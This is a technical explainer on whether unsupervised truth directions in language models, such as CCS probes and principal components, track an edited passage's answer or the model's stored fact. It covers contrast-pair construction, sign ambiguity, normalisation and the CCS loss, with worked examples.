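# Whether unsupervised truth directions follow an edited passage or the model's stored fact

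## The edited passage, the stored fact and the idea of a truth direction

A language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from the text in its prompt, and the two usually agree. To study cases where they conflict, researchers edit a passage so that it supports a false answer, then give it to a model that learned the true one. In separate work, researchers look for a *truth direction*, a line in the space of a model's internal states along which true and false statements tend to separate. Combining the two kinds of research raises the question of whether a truth direction marks the passage's answer or the one learned in training as true.

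Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, illustrate the conflict with the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The true answer is Germany, and the original passage begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". The edited passage replaces Germany with Taiwan and keeps the date. Germany is the *stored answer*, which the model learned in training and gives when asked without a passage. Taiwan is the *passage answer*, which the text in the prompt supports. In this illustration, the model outputs Germany for both passages.

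### How entity substitution works

Entity substitution means replacing every mention of the true answer in a passage with another entity, usually one of the same type. Longpre and colleagues automated this for a question *q*, its answer *a* and a passage *c* that contains *a*. They used spaCy, a language-processing program, to find answers that are named entities and link them to their entries in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. They kept only answers that are persons, dates, numbers, organisations or locations. Their method then draws a replacement *a′* according to a stated policy and substitutes it for every occurrence of *a*, which produces a new passage *c′* and leaves the question unchanged.

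The policies differ in where the replacement comes from. The table shows how each one changes a passage about who guards the gates of heaven, where the true answer is Saint Peter. It also gives the results of a human check on 80 to 100 examples per row. "Fluent" is the share of replacements that graders found grammatical in the passage. "Correct" is the share of examples in which the answer graders highlighted matched the intended one.

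| Policy | Source of the replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity substitution | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
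| Alias substitution | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Original passage | No replacement | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

Corpus and popularity substitution produce false answers of the right type, which are the kind of rival answer at issue here. Alias substitution uses another name for the same answer, so it contradicts nothing and serves as a control. After an alias edit, the model that Longpre and colleagues tested still gave neither name at least 15% of the time on questions it had answered correctly before. Some of the change in the model's answers after any substitution therefore comes from the editing itself.

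The procedure also leaves the rest of the passage unchanged, and that text may still point to the original entity. For example, the date April 6, 1917 fits Germany but not Taiwan. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker case, in which an edit makes London the capital of the USA while the same sentence places the Washington Monument there. If a direction ranks Germany above Taiwan, it may therefore be responding to the fact the model learned in training, to the unedited words, or to both.

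### When an edited passage really conflicts

An edited passage contradicts what a model has stored only if the model has stored the fact. The direct test is to ask the question without a passage, which researchers call closed-book questioning. If the model gives the true answer, the question paired with the original passage is an *agreeing item*, and the question paired with the edited passage is a *conflicting item*. If the model does not give the true answer, there is no true stored answer for the edited passage to conflict with, and outputting "Taiwan" shows only that the model can copy from a text.

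Longpre and colleagues used a looser filter. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt, but a model can do this by reading the answer in the passage, without having stored the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, show how this could mislead. They gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question about the same fact, and some of the smaller models almost never output the true author of a book. The GPT-2 models, and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, recalled none of the authors even without a false statement, so their wrong answers don't show that the prompt overrode a stored fact. Models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so for those facts the prompt and the stored fact do compete.

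Later studies filter more strictly. Xie and colleagues ask the model for a closed-book answer and a text supporting it. They then ask again with that text as evidence and drop every item on which the answer changes. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities, this removed 2.3% to 16.6% of items, depending on the model. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, keep an item only if the model gives the same answer to several paraphrased prompts and explicitly rejects the alternative. Both filters keep any firm answer, true or false, but a test of truth directions also needs the stored answer to be true.

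The check changes the results more for some models than for others. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) split 450 PopQA questions by whether a model had answered them correctly closed-book. The prompt then restated the model's earlier answer and added a sentence contradicting it. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the contradicting answer on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the gap was under five percentage points.

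### What models output when the sources disagree

Longpre and colleagues measured how often a model keeps the stored answer with a memorisation ratio,

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of outputs that match the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that match the substitute. Outputs that match neither drop out. For T5, a text-generating model that they had trained further on a question set called Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions themselves. It was 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. Size mattered a great deal: on familiar material the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% between the 60-million-parameter and the 11-billion-parameter versions. So did training. When the researchers added substituted passages to the training data, the 29.5% fell to 2.6%.

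Xie and colleagues found that models often kept the stored answer when the evidence was edited by word-for-word substitution, as in 2021, but rarely did when ChatGPT wrote a fluent passage from scratch in support of the rival answer. Given two such passages and nothing else, ChatGPT kept its stored answer on 3.7% of PopQA items and GPT-4 on 8.9%. When the prompt held one passage for each answer, the figures were 43.0% and 65.4%. Any support in the prompt thus makes a model much more likely to keep its stored answer, which is a reason to take the leftover words in an edited passage seriously.

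The wording of the task also matters, and is probably the largest factor. In a 2026 study, Jeripity Venkata put a single contradicting sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer in that sentence 97.6% to 99.1% of the time. If the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn, the rate fell to about 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5, but barely changed for Gemini. On a subset of 100 questions, telling the models to use their own knowledge and not the document lowered the rate to between 6% and 12% for all three. The same instruction was much less effective for Llama 4 Maverick (51%) and DeepSeek V3 (71%).

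Such an instruction does not always make a model give its stored answer, though. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge with a passage in the prompt. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Part of the gap between these studies may be because Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and because Sun and colleagues drew their items from questions with more than one defensible answer.

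Smaller changes can matter just as much. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points. Elaborating the false claim into a coherent passage raised the probability of the passage answer in all 31 of their models. Constructed conflicts also may not closely resemble ordinary use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a review of one group's research, reports that synthetic data exaggerate how often models reject a context. It also reports that contexts override facts that never change, such as who fought whom in 1917, more easily than facts that do.

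The useful comparison for a truth direction is therefore with the same model's output on the same prompt, because there is no single behavioural baseline.

### Activations, probes and truth directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long vector of numbers for each token and updates that vector in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an *activation*. Each update can draw on earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a statement can carry information about the whole statement and any passage before it.

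Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, located such information by transplanting activations. They ran LLaMA-2 models on a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and saved the activations. Then they ran the models on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada), swapped in one saved activation at a time, and recorded how far the output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The influential positions were the city's name, the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and the very end of the prompt. In most of their later work on the 13-billion-parameter model, they read the activation over that punctuation mark at layer 15.

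A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input. It multiplies each number in the activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*θ* · *x* + *b*),

where *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *θ* form a vector of the same length as the activation, and so they define a direction in the same space. If statements with a high score along *θ* are mostly true and statements with a low score mostly false, *θ* is a candidate truth direction. A typical recipe appears in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026): take the final token's activation at one layer, subtract the average over the dataset, drop the constant *b*, and fit the weights on 70% of the labelled statements, keeping the rest for testing. Other methods need no labels and work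 from pairs of prompts that assert opposite answers.

High accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence, since a probe can rely on anything that correlates with truth in that dataset. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested whether probes transfer to other datasets. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested how much of this kind of transfer the wording alone could explain. A classifier given only the words of statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish words, while the probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99. Marks and Tegmark also added a direction fitted on city statements to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false vocabulary statements. The model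 then treated those statements largely as true, with the best direction producing 85% of the full effect.

There is good evidence that large models encode something close to truth in a roughly linear way, though *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, finds that a single axis captures only part of what a full probe can read. This gap grows with the share of facts that the model cannot produce, which is another reason to run the closed-book check.

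A reading along a truth direction can differ from the model's output. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the label-free search to find what models know "distinct from what they say". In one test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of the outputs of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its encoder, the half that processes the prompt, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe on the decoder, the half that writes the answer, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the output did. The result can therefore depend on which part of the model is probed. However, the false content may not have caused the drops in accuracy, since correctly answered questions in the same position affected the models in a similar way.

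A truth probe also differs from a probe for the source of an answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examines activations to identify where an output came from, and *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes earlier work of the same kind. Such a probe may detect that a model is relying on the passage without showing which answer the model represents as true.

### Two properties that ordinary data cannot separate

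Suppose a researcher fits a truth direction on questions with accurate passages. For each candidate answer, let *w* be 1 if the answer is true in the world and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 if the passage supports the answer and 0 otherwise. On these agreeing items, *w* and *c* are always equal, so a direction that tracks *w* gets the same score as one that tracks *c*, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. On a conflicting item with two candidates, *c* = 1 − *w*, so a direction that ranks the answers correctly according to *w* ranks them incorrectly according to *c*.

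Published truth directions come from data that don't settle whether the directions follow a passage or the model's stored fact. Marks and Tegmark used bare statements with no passage, and they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". The ten datasets Burns and colleagues used include natural-language inference, where the right label depends on a text in the prompt, and common-sense questions, where it depends on facts about the world.

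A direction fitted on true and false statements can track a property that merely accompanies truth in those statements. Marks and Tegmark fitted a mass-mean direction, the average activation of true statements minus that of false ones, on sentences of the form "*x* is larger than *y*". In the 13-billion-parameter model, it labelled only 7% of "smaller than" sentences correctly, well below chance. The direction evidently tracked a feature that correlated positively with truth in the first set and negatively in the second. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it labelled 55% correctly. Support from the passage could be such a feature when a researcher fits a direction on items where the passage and the stored fact agree, then tests it on items where they conflict.

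Theory gives some reason to expect truth directions to be linked to stored facts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to occur near other true statements. The model first memorised facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed. A signal built on memorised facts ought to favour the stored answer. But this mechanism also makes the signal useful for judging what kind of text the model is reading, which an edited passage changes.

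Adding a passage to the prompt changes the direction that separates true from false responses in a model's activations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this direction as the difference between the activations for true and false responses to a statement, with and without a context in the prompt. In four models, contexts that contradicted stored knowledge turned the direction further than contexts that agreed with that knowledge. The size of the turn alone is not enough to tell which answer ends up on the "true" side.

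Settling that would take two tests. One would fit a direction on items where the passage and the stored fact agree, then apply it to items where they conflict. The other would fit the direction on conflicting items from the start. No published study appears to do either with entity-substituted passages and score both answers, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that share only part of this design.

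## Building the contrast pairs and scoring which answer is recovered

Both tests start by turning the edited passage into *contrast pairs*, pairs of prompts that are identical except that they assert opposite answers. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves an activation from each, and looks for a direction along which the two activations differ in the same way across many pairs.

Burns and colleagues proposed two main ways of finding a truth direction without labels. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains a linear probe to give the two halves of each pair confident probabilities that sum to one. The other method takes the *top principal component*, the direction of greatest variance among the differences between paired activations. The mass-mean direction can use the same pairs, but it needs labels.

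### Two formats for a pair

The question about the First World War can produce pairs in either of these formats:

| Format | Text before the answer | First half ends with | Second half ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Edited passage, question, "Is the answer Taiwan?" | Yes | No |
| Completion | Edited passage, question | Germany | Taiwan |

The yes/no format takes one candidate answer at a time, so a question with the candidates Germany and Taiwan gives two contrast pairs, one for each. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used almost this layout for science questions in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Their prompt contains a supporting passage, the question, a candidate answer and then "No" or "Yes". They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, which for the science questions meant saying yes if the candidate occurred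 in the passage.

In the completion format, each member of a pair ends with one of the two candidate answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, give the example "Between green and blue, grass is", completed with either colour. Burns and colleagues used both formats. Their pairs end with "yes" or "no" for some tasks, "positive" or "negative" for film reviews, and whole sentences for questions about physical common sense.

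The answer format affects what a direction can pick up. "Yes" and "No" are exact negations, so their probabilities should sum to one. Germany and Taiwan exclude each other but could both be wrong, so their probabilities should sum to at most one. The two names also differ in many ways unrelated to truth, and these differences vary from item to item. One such difference is that only Taiwan appears in the edited passage.

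In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the two choices often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest contrastive direction in Llama-2-7B tracked this unintended difference in sentiment and did little better than chance at finding the right choice. The second strongest direction was 70% accurate.

Accuracy can also depend on where the activation is read. For statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem's top principal component was 99% accurate at the answer word and 51% accurate at the full stop after it. The median accuracy of CCS was 99% at the answer word and 98% at the full stop. A comparison between methods on edited passages should therefore report both positions, or at least use the same position for every method.

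### Normalisation, and why the answers must change sides

The most obvious difference between the halves of a yes/no pair is the last word, which says nothing about truth by itself. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average activation of each side before they fit anything:

*x̃*ᵢ⁺ = *x*ᵢ⁺ − *μ*⁺  and  *x̃*ᵢ⁻ = *x*ᵢ⁻ − *μ*⁻.

Here *x*ᵢ⁺ and *x*ᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two halves of pair *i*, *μ*⁺ is the mean over all first halves, and *μ*⁻ is the mean over all second halves. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, also divide by each side's standard deviation. Mallen and colleagues use a stronger procedure, which erases all linear information about which answer word came last. A direction *θ* then gives each pair the score

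*s*ᵢ = *θ* · (*x̃*ᵢ⁺ − *x̃*ᵢ⁻),

and a positive score favours the first half.

Subtracting the averages removes anything that is constant on a side, and this can include the signal itself. A simplified model shows how. Let *m*ᵢ be whatever the two halves share, *k* the effect of the side's usual wording, and *t* the direction that marks an answer as true. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the model marks the first half as true and −1 if it marks the second. Then

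*x*ᵢ⁺ = *m*ᵢ + *k* + *y*ᵢ*t*  and  *x*ᵢ⁻ = *m*ᵢ − *k* − *y*ᵢ*t*.

After normalisation, the difference between the halves is

*x̃*ᵢ⁺ − *x̃*ᵢ⁻ = 2(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)*t*,

where *ȳ* is the average of *y*ᵢ. The wording effect *k* has gone, as intended. But suppose that the stored answer always comes first and that the model marks it as true. Then *y*ᵢ and *ȳ* are both 1, and the difference is zero. The same thing happens if the model marks the passage answer as true, because that answer always comes second. In both cases, any direction that the method returns reflects something else.

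Partial imbalance weakens the signal less than complete imbalance does. If the stored answer comes first in a fraction *r* of the items, the variance of the signal is 4*r*(1 − *r*) times its value in a balanced set. This factor is 0.96 when *r* is 0.6, but only 0.36 when *r* is 0.9.

The remedy is to randomise which answer goes on which side, or to split the sides exactly in half if the dataset is small. Burns and colleagues randomised for news topics, assigning the correct topic and a wrong one to the two labels at random. The same problem is easier to miss in the yes/no format. If every pair asks about the passage's answer, "Yes" is always right according to the passage and always wrong according to the stored fact. Asking about both candidate answers for each question makes "Yes" right half the time according to either source.

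The simplified model probably overstates the danger. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, fitted probes on one-sided sets of solutions to maths problems. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and principal-component probes did about as well or better when fitted on only incorrect solutions, but significantly worse when fitted on only correct ones. One possible reason is that the truth signal is stronger in some items than in others, so subtracting the average leaves some of it. It would still be unwise to rely on probes working with one-sided sets.

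The position of the passage answer also needs to be balanced in the test set. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset with its own averages when they applied a direction from one dataset to another, and Laurito and colleagues also normalise their test sets separately. If the passage answer always came first in a set of conflicting items, this normalisation would centre the scores on zero, and a direction that followed the passage perfectly could appear to follow it only about half the time.

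### Why accuracy alone cannot name the answer

With only two candidates, the labels that follow the fact and the labels that follow the passage are exact opposites on every conflicting item. A readout's accuracies by these two sets of labels therefore always add up to one:

*A*(fact) = 1 − *A*(passage).

A readout that is 80% accurate for the passage is 20% accurate for the fact. Reversing its sign, so that high scores become low ones, swaps these accuracies but leaves the line through activation space unchanged. How far the accuracy is from 50% shows how cleanly the readout separates the two answers, and only the sign shows which one is scored as true.

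In one evaluation, Mallen and colleagues keep only the examples where the correct labels and Bob's labels disagree. They then compute the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe fully matches the correct labels, and 0 means it fully matches Bob's.

Labels don't solve the problem if a researcher uses them only on items where the passage and the stored fact conflict. Switching from labels based on the passage to labels based on the stored fact swaps the two groups in the mass-mean calculation, which only reverses the direction. The researcher's choice of labels then decides which answer the direction marks as true.

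### Why the sign is open, and how benchmarks hide it

CCS and the top principal component don't determine the sign of the direction *θ*. If a CCS probe gives Germany a probability of 0.9 and Taiwan 0.1, the probabilities are confident and sum to one, as CCS requires. The reversed probe, which gives Germany 0.1 and Taiwan 0.9, meets the same requirements equally well. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because the differences between activations vary just as much along *θ* as along −*θ*. Mallen and colleagues call this a "sign ambiguity".

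CCS also starts each run from a random direction, so repeated runs on the same data can end with opposite signs. If half the runs follow the passage on 80% of items and the other half on 20%, their average is 50%, even though every run found the same direction apart from its sign. The sign needs to be set separately for each run.

Burns and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by scoring both signs on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues likewise chose the sign with the higher AUROC. This is reasonable for measuring how well a method can find one known property. But when the passage and the stored fact conflict, it hides which one the direction follows. A direction that follows the stored fact 80% of the time and one that follows the passage 80% of the time both score 80%.

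Picking the better sign also inflates the accuracy of uninformative directions. If a readout chose between two answers at random, the better of its two accuracies would average 62% on ten items and 54% on a hundred. Mallen and colleagues cite Fabien Roger's earlier finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC through the choice of sign alone. They therefore compared their results with ten million random probes, and found that directions that discriminated reasonably well were fairly common.

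### Fixing the sign

The simplest remedy is to set the sign using agreeing items, where the passage and the stored fact support the same answer. The researcher chooses the sign that more often ranks this answer above a wrong one, then keeps it for the conflicting items. Mallen and colleagues follow the same principle in their main transfer tests. Before applying a probe in another setting, they reverse it if its AUROC is below 0.5 on labelled data from the setting where they fitted it.

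Choosing a direction's sign takes few labels if the direction works well on agreeing items. With 25 labeled items, a direction that is 80% accurate would get the wrong sign less than 0.1% of the time, but one that is 55% accurate would get it about 31% of the time. Researchers should therefore drop directions that do badly on uncontested questions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) applies a strict version of this check to Gemma 3, keeping only the 70 of 100 CCS runs that classified generic factual questions with at least 90% accuracy.

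A direction derived only from conflicting items may also have poor accuracy on agreeing items because it combines opposite responses to the passage and to memory. In conflicting items, the passage and memory always support different answers, so a direction can respond positively to support from one and negatively to support from the other. In agreeing items, both support the same answer, so these responses oppose each other. If they are equally strong, they cancel out and leave the sign undefined, even though the direction separates the two answers well on conflicting items.

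Burns and colleagues also describe a way to fix the sign without labels, though they did not use it in their evaluations. If two statements fall on opposite sides of the direction, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement and joining them with "or" a true one. For an edited passage, one could test "The United States fought Germany and Taiwan". If the question has only one right answer, this statement is false whether the model relies on the passage or its stored fact. The test therefore identifies which end of the direction means "false" without favouring either answer, provided the model can evaluate such combinations.

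Another approach is to mix agreeing and conflicting items so that the two sets of labels are no longer exact opposites. The table shows how a direction that always marks the passage answer as true would score at different conflict shares (the fraction of items that conflict).

| Conflict share | Accuracy for the passage | Accuracy for the fact | Accuracy for the fact, better of two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
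| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If 0% or 100% of the test items conflict, a researcher who reports the better sign cannot tell a direction that follows the passage from one that always follows the stored fact. The two are easiest to tell apart at 50%, where the two sets of labels are unrelated. Only the test set needs this mixture. Mixing the fitting data may change the direction itself, so it is a different experiment from fitting on conflicting items alone.

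### Adding a third candidate

With two candidate answers, a gain for the passage answer is a loss for the stored one. Adding a third answer that is false and that the edited passage does not support removes this constraint. For example, a researcher could also ask whether the United States fought France in the First World War. Taiwan's score minus France's measures support from the passage, and Germany's score minus France's measures support from memory. Both differences can be positive, which would mean that the direction responds to both sources.

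The yes/no format suits this design because each candidate gets its own pair. "Yes" is then right for one candidate in three under either set of labels, so normalisation keeps 89% of the variance of the signal in the simplified model. The scores should come from separate pairs with no rule linking them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule, which says that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. The rule is sensible for assigning labels, but here it would make the two kinds of support depend on each other again.

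Schouten and Bloem used a similar design to separate truth from negation. For each city, they wrote four statements, affirming or denying that it was in the right or the wrong country. They found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2 that together encoded truth and negation. Truth and support from the passage can be combined in the same way. The right answer to an agreeing item is both true and supported, and the answers Germany, Taiwan and France to the conflicting item give the other three combinations.

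The third candidate should also appear in the passage, so that a preference for Taiwan over France cannot come from mention alone. Existing datasets don't separate support from mention. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 items by entity substitution and required the replacement to appear in the edited passage but not in the original. In an audit of 200 items, all from the half based on the SQuAD question set, the true answer had disappeared from every passage. In such items, the model has just read the passage answer but not the true one.

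Each edit is also worth checking to see that it worked. Ju and colleagues print an example from the other, TriviaQA-based half of the dataset in which the intended answer is Sri Lanka but the passage still gives the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This passage supports the stored answer, so counting such items as conflicts would overstate how often a direction follows the model's stored facts.

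### The passage-following rate

Once the sign is fixed, one number can describe which answer a direction favours. The *passage-following rate* is the share of conflicting items on which a readout ranks the passage answer above the stored one:

*P* = (conflicting items with the passage answer ranked higher) / (all conflicting items).

In the completion format, the sign of the score *s* shows which answer ranks higher. In the yes/no format, the researcher calculates *s* for each candidate and compares the two. A rate of 100% means the direction always ranks the passage's answer higher, and 0% means it always ranks the stored fact higher.

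Suppose a direction ranks the right answer higher on only 3 of 20 agreeing items. The researcher reverses the direction, which raises the score to 17 of 20, and then applies it to ten conflicting items with the sides balanced.

| Item | Answer in the first half | Score as fitted | Score after reversal | Answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stored | +1.2 | −1.2 | Passage |
| 2 | Passage | −0.8 | +0.8 | Passage |
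| 3 | Passage | +0.3 | −0.3 | Stored |
| 4 | Stored | +0.9 | −0.9 | Passage |
| 5 | Stored | −0.5 | +0.5 | Stored |
| 6 | Passage | −1.5 | +1.5 | Passage |
| 7 | Stored | +0.4 | −0.4 | Passage |
| 8 | Passage | −0.6 | +0.6 | Passage |
| 9 | Stored | +0.8 | −0.8 | Passage |
| 10 | Passage | −0.2 | +0.2 | Passage |

The passage answer ranks higher on eight of the ten items, so *P* is 80%. Without the agreeing items, a researcher might have scored the direction against the true answers and kept the sign that gave higher accuracy. They would then have measured 80% accuracy at recovering the truth, even though the direction follows the passage.

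Ten items are far too few for a real test, because coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. With 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 87%.

The rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy on agreeing items. If *P* is 50% and the direction is also near chance on agreeing items, it probably tracks nothing relevant. If *P* is 50% but accuracy on agreeing items is 95%, the direction tracks something related to the right answer, and the passage and the stored fact influence it about equally. A third candidate answer can show whether a direction that mostly follows the passage still carries information about the stored fact. A direction with a rate of 80% might rank the stored answer above the third candidate on nearly every item, which means it still carries that information, or on only half of them, which gives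 no sign that it does.

The model's own output can be scored in the same way, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. This score differs slightly from the memorisation ratio *M* of Longpre and colleagues, which is calculated from freely generated answers. Among the generated answers that match either name, the share that follows the passage is 1 − *M*. If the output follows the passage on 95% of items and the direction does so on 80%, the direction recovers the stored answer on some items where the output does not. If both rates are 95%, the direction may still have found a separate representation of truth, but these items provide no evidence of one.

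## What contrast-consistent search rewards when two answers are available

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, so its training doesn't specify whether to find the stored answer or the passage answer. It trains a probe to minimize a number called the loss, and the direction it returns depends on which property of the activations makes the loss smallest. Burns and colleagues expected that property to be truth, because they thought few other features of a language model would be consistent between a statement and its negation. Support from a passage is consistent in the same way, so the loss formula alone does not determine which of the two CCS will find.

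### The two parts of the loss

CCS fits a linear probe, with weights *θ* and constant *b*, to the normalised activations. Write *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the probabilities it gives to the two halves of a pair. CCS chooses *θ* and *b* to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min{*p*⁺, *p*⁻}².

The first term, the *consistency loss*, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should if exactly one half is true. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything also brings this loss to zero. The second term, the *confidence loss*, penalises such a probe by squaring the smaller of the two probabilities. On its own, this term would be zero for a useless probe that gives both halves a probability of zero. The table shows how the terms work together.

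| *p*⁺ (Germany) | *p*⁻ (Taiwan) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After fitting, CCS combines the two outputs into one estimate, ½(*p*⁺ + 1 − *p*⁻), and picks the first half if this exceeds 0.5.

The fourth row shows that a probe that can only output one constant does best at 0.4, because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near zero but not near one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed this asymmetry by taking the minimum over *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. Schouten and Bloem adopted the symmetric version, while *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, still uses the original. The two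 versions agree whenever *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ sum to one.

### Why passage support passes the same test

In one pair for the edited passage about the First World War, the first half ends with "Germany" and the second with "Taiwan". A perfect probe for truth outputs 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, while a perfect probe for support from the passage outputs 0 and 1. Both probes have a loss of zero because each one's outputs sum to one and are fully confident.

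The yes/no format gives the same result, because changing the last word reverses both properties. Any property that belongs to exactly one half of every pair can satisfy CCS. The formula contains nothing about the world, the model's training or the correct answer.

A probe can't satisfy both terms of the loss by reading a property that both halves of a contrast pair share. The topic of the passage, for example, is the same in both halves, so a probe that reads the topic gives them equal probabilities and is penalized by the consistency term, the confidence term, or both. The loss therefore excludes many irrelevant features, but it doesn't exclude agreement with the edited passage.

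A probe that perfectly tracks either the edited passage or the model's stored fact has zero loss under contrast-consistent search (CCS), whether the two agree or conflict. If CCS finds one more often than the other, the difference must come from how the activations represent them.

### A worked example

Suppose truth in the world separates the two halves of each pair by 3 units along one direction, and passage support separates them by 2 units along a perpendicular direction. Suppose also that there is no other variation and *b* is zero. After normalisation, the halves lie at +1.5 and −1.5 along the truth direction, and at +1 and −1 along the passage direction.

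A probe of length 1 along the truth direction outputs σ(1.5) = 0.818 for one half and σ(−1.5) = 0.182 for the other. These sum to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is 0.182² = 0.033. A probe of the same length along the passage direction outputs σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−1) = 0.269. Its consistency loss is also zero, but its confidence loss is 0.269² = 0.072. The truth direction has the lower CCS loss only because it separates the halves more widely. If the passage direction separated them by 3 units and the truth direction by 2, the passage direction would have the lower loss.

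Whether a passage probe or a truth probe has the lower loss depends on the probes' lengths, because a probe's output depends on its length multiplied by the separation. A passage probe of length 1.5 has the same loss as a truth probe of length 1.

| Length of the probe | Loss along the truth direction | Loss along the passage direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.0022 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.00004 |
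| 10 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

If the probe can grow without limit, both losses approach zero, and the loss no longer distinguishes between the directions in practice. The result then depends on the starting point and on any noise that makes some pairs harder to separate along one direction than along the other. Researchers run the method under conditions close to these. Farquhar and colleagues started their probes at a length of about 1 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data, with no penalty on length. But training eventually stops, so a more widely separated feature probably keeps some advantage.

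#### Which direction a run ends on

The mix of items affects what CCS can find. Suppose half of them conflict and the researcher holds the probe at length 1. Turning the probe from the truth direction towards the passage direction raises the loss from 0.033 to a peak of 0.138, at about 56 degrees. At that angle, the probe gives both halves of every conflicting pair a probability of 0.5. The loss then falls to 0.072 at the passage direction. Both directions are therefore local minima, so any small turn away from either one raises the loss.

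A run that starts less than 56 degrees from the truth direction moves towards it, and any other run moves towards the passage-support direction. With random starting angles in this two-dimensional picture, about 63% of runs would end at the truth direction and 37% at the passage-support direction.

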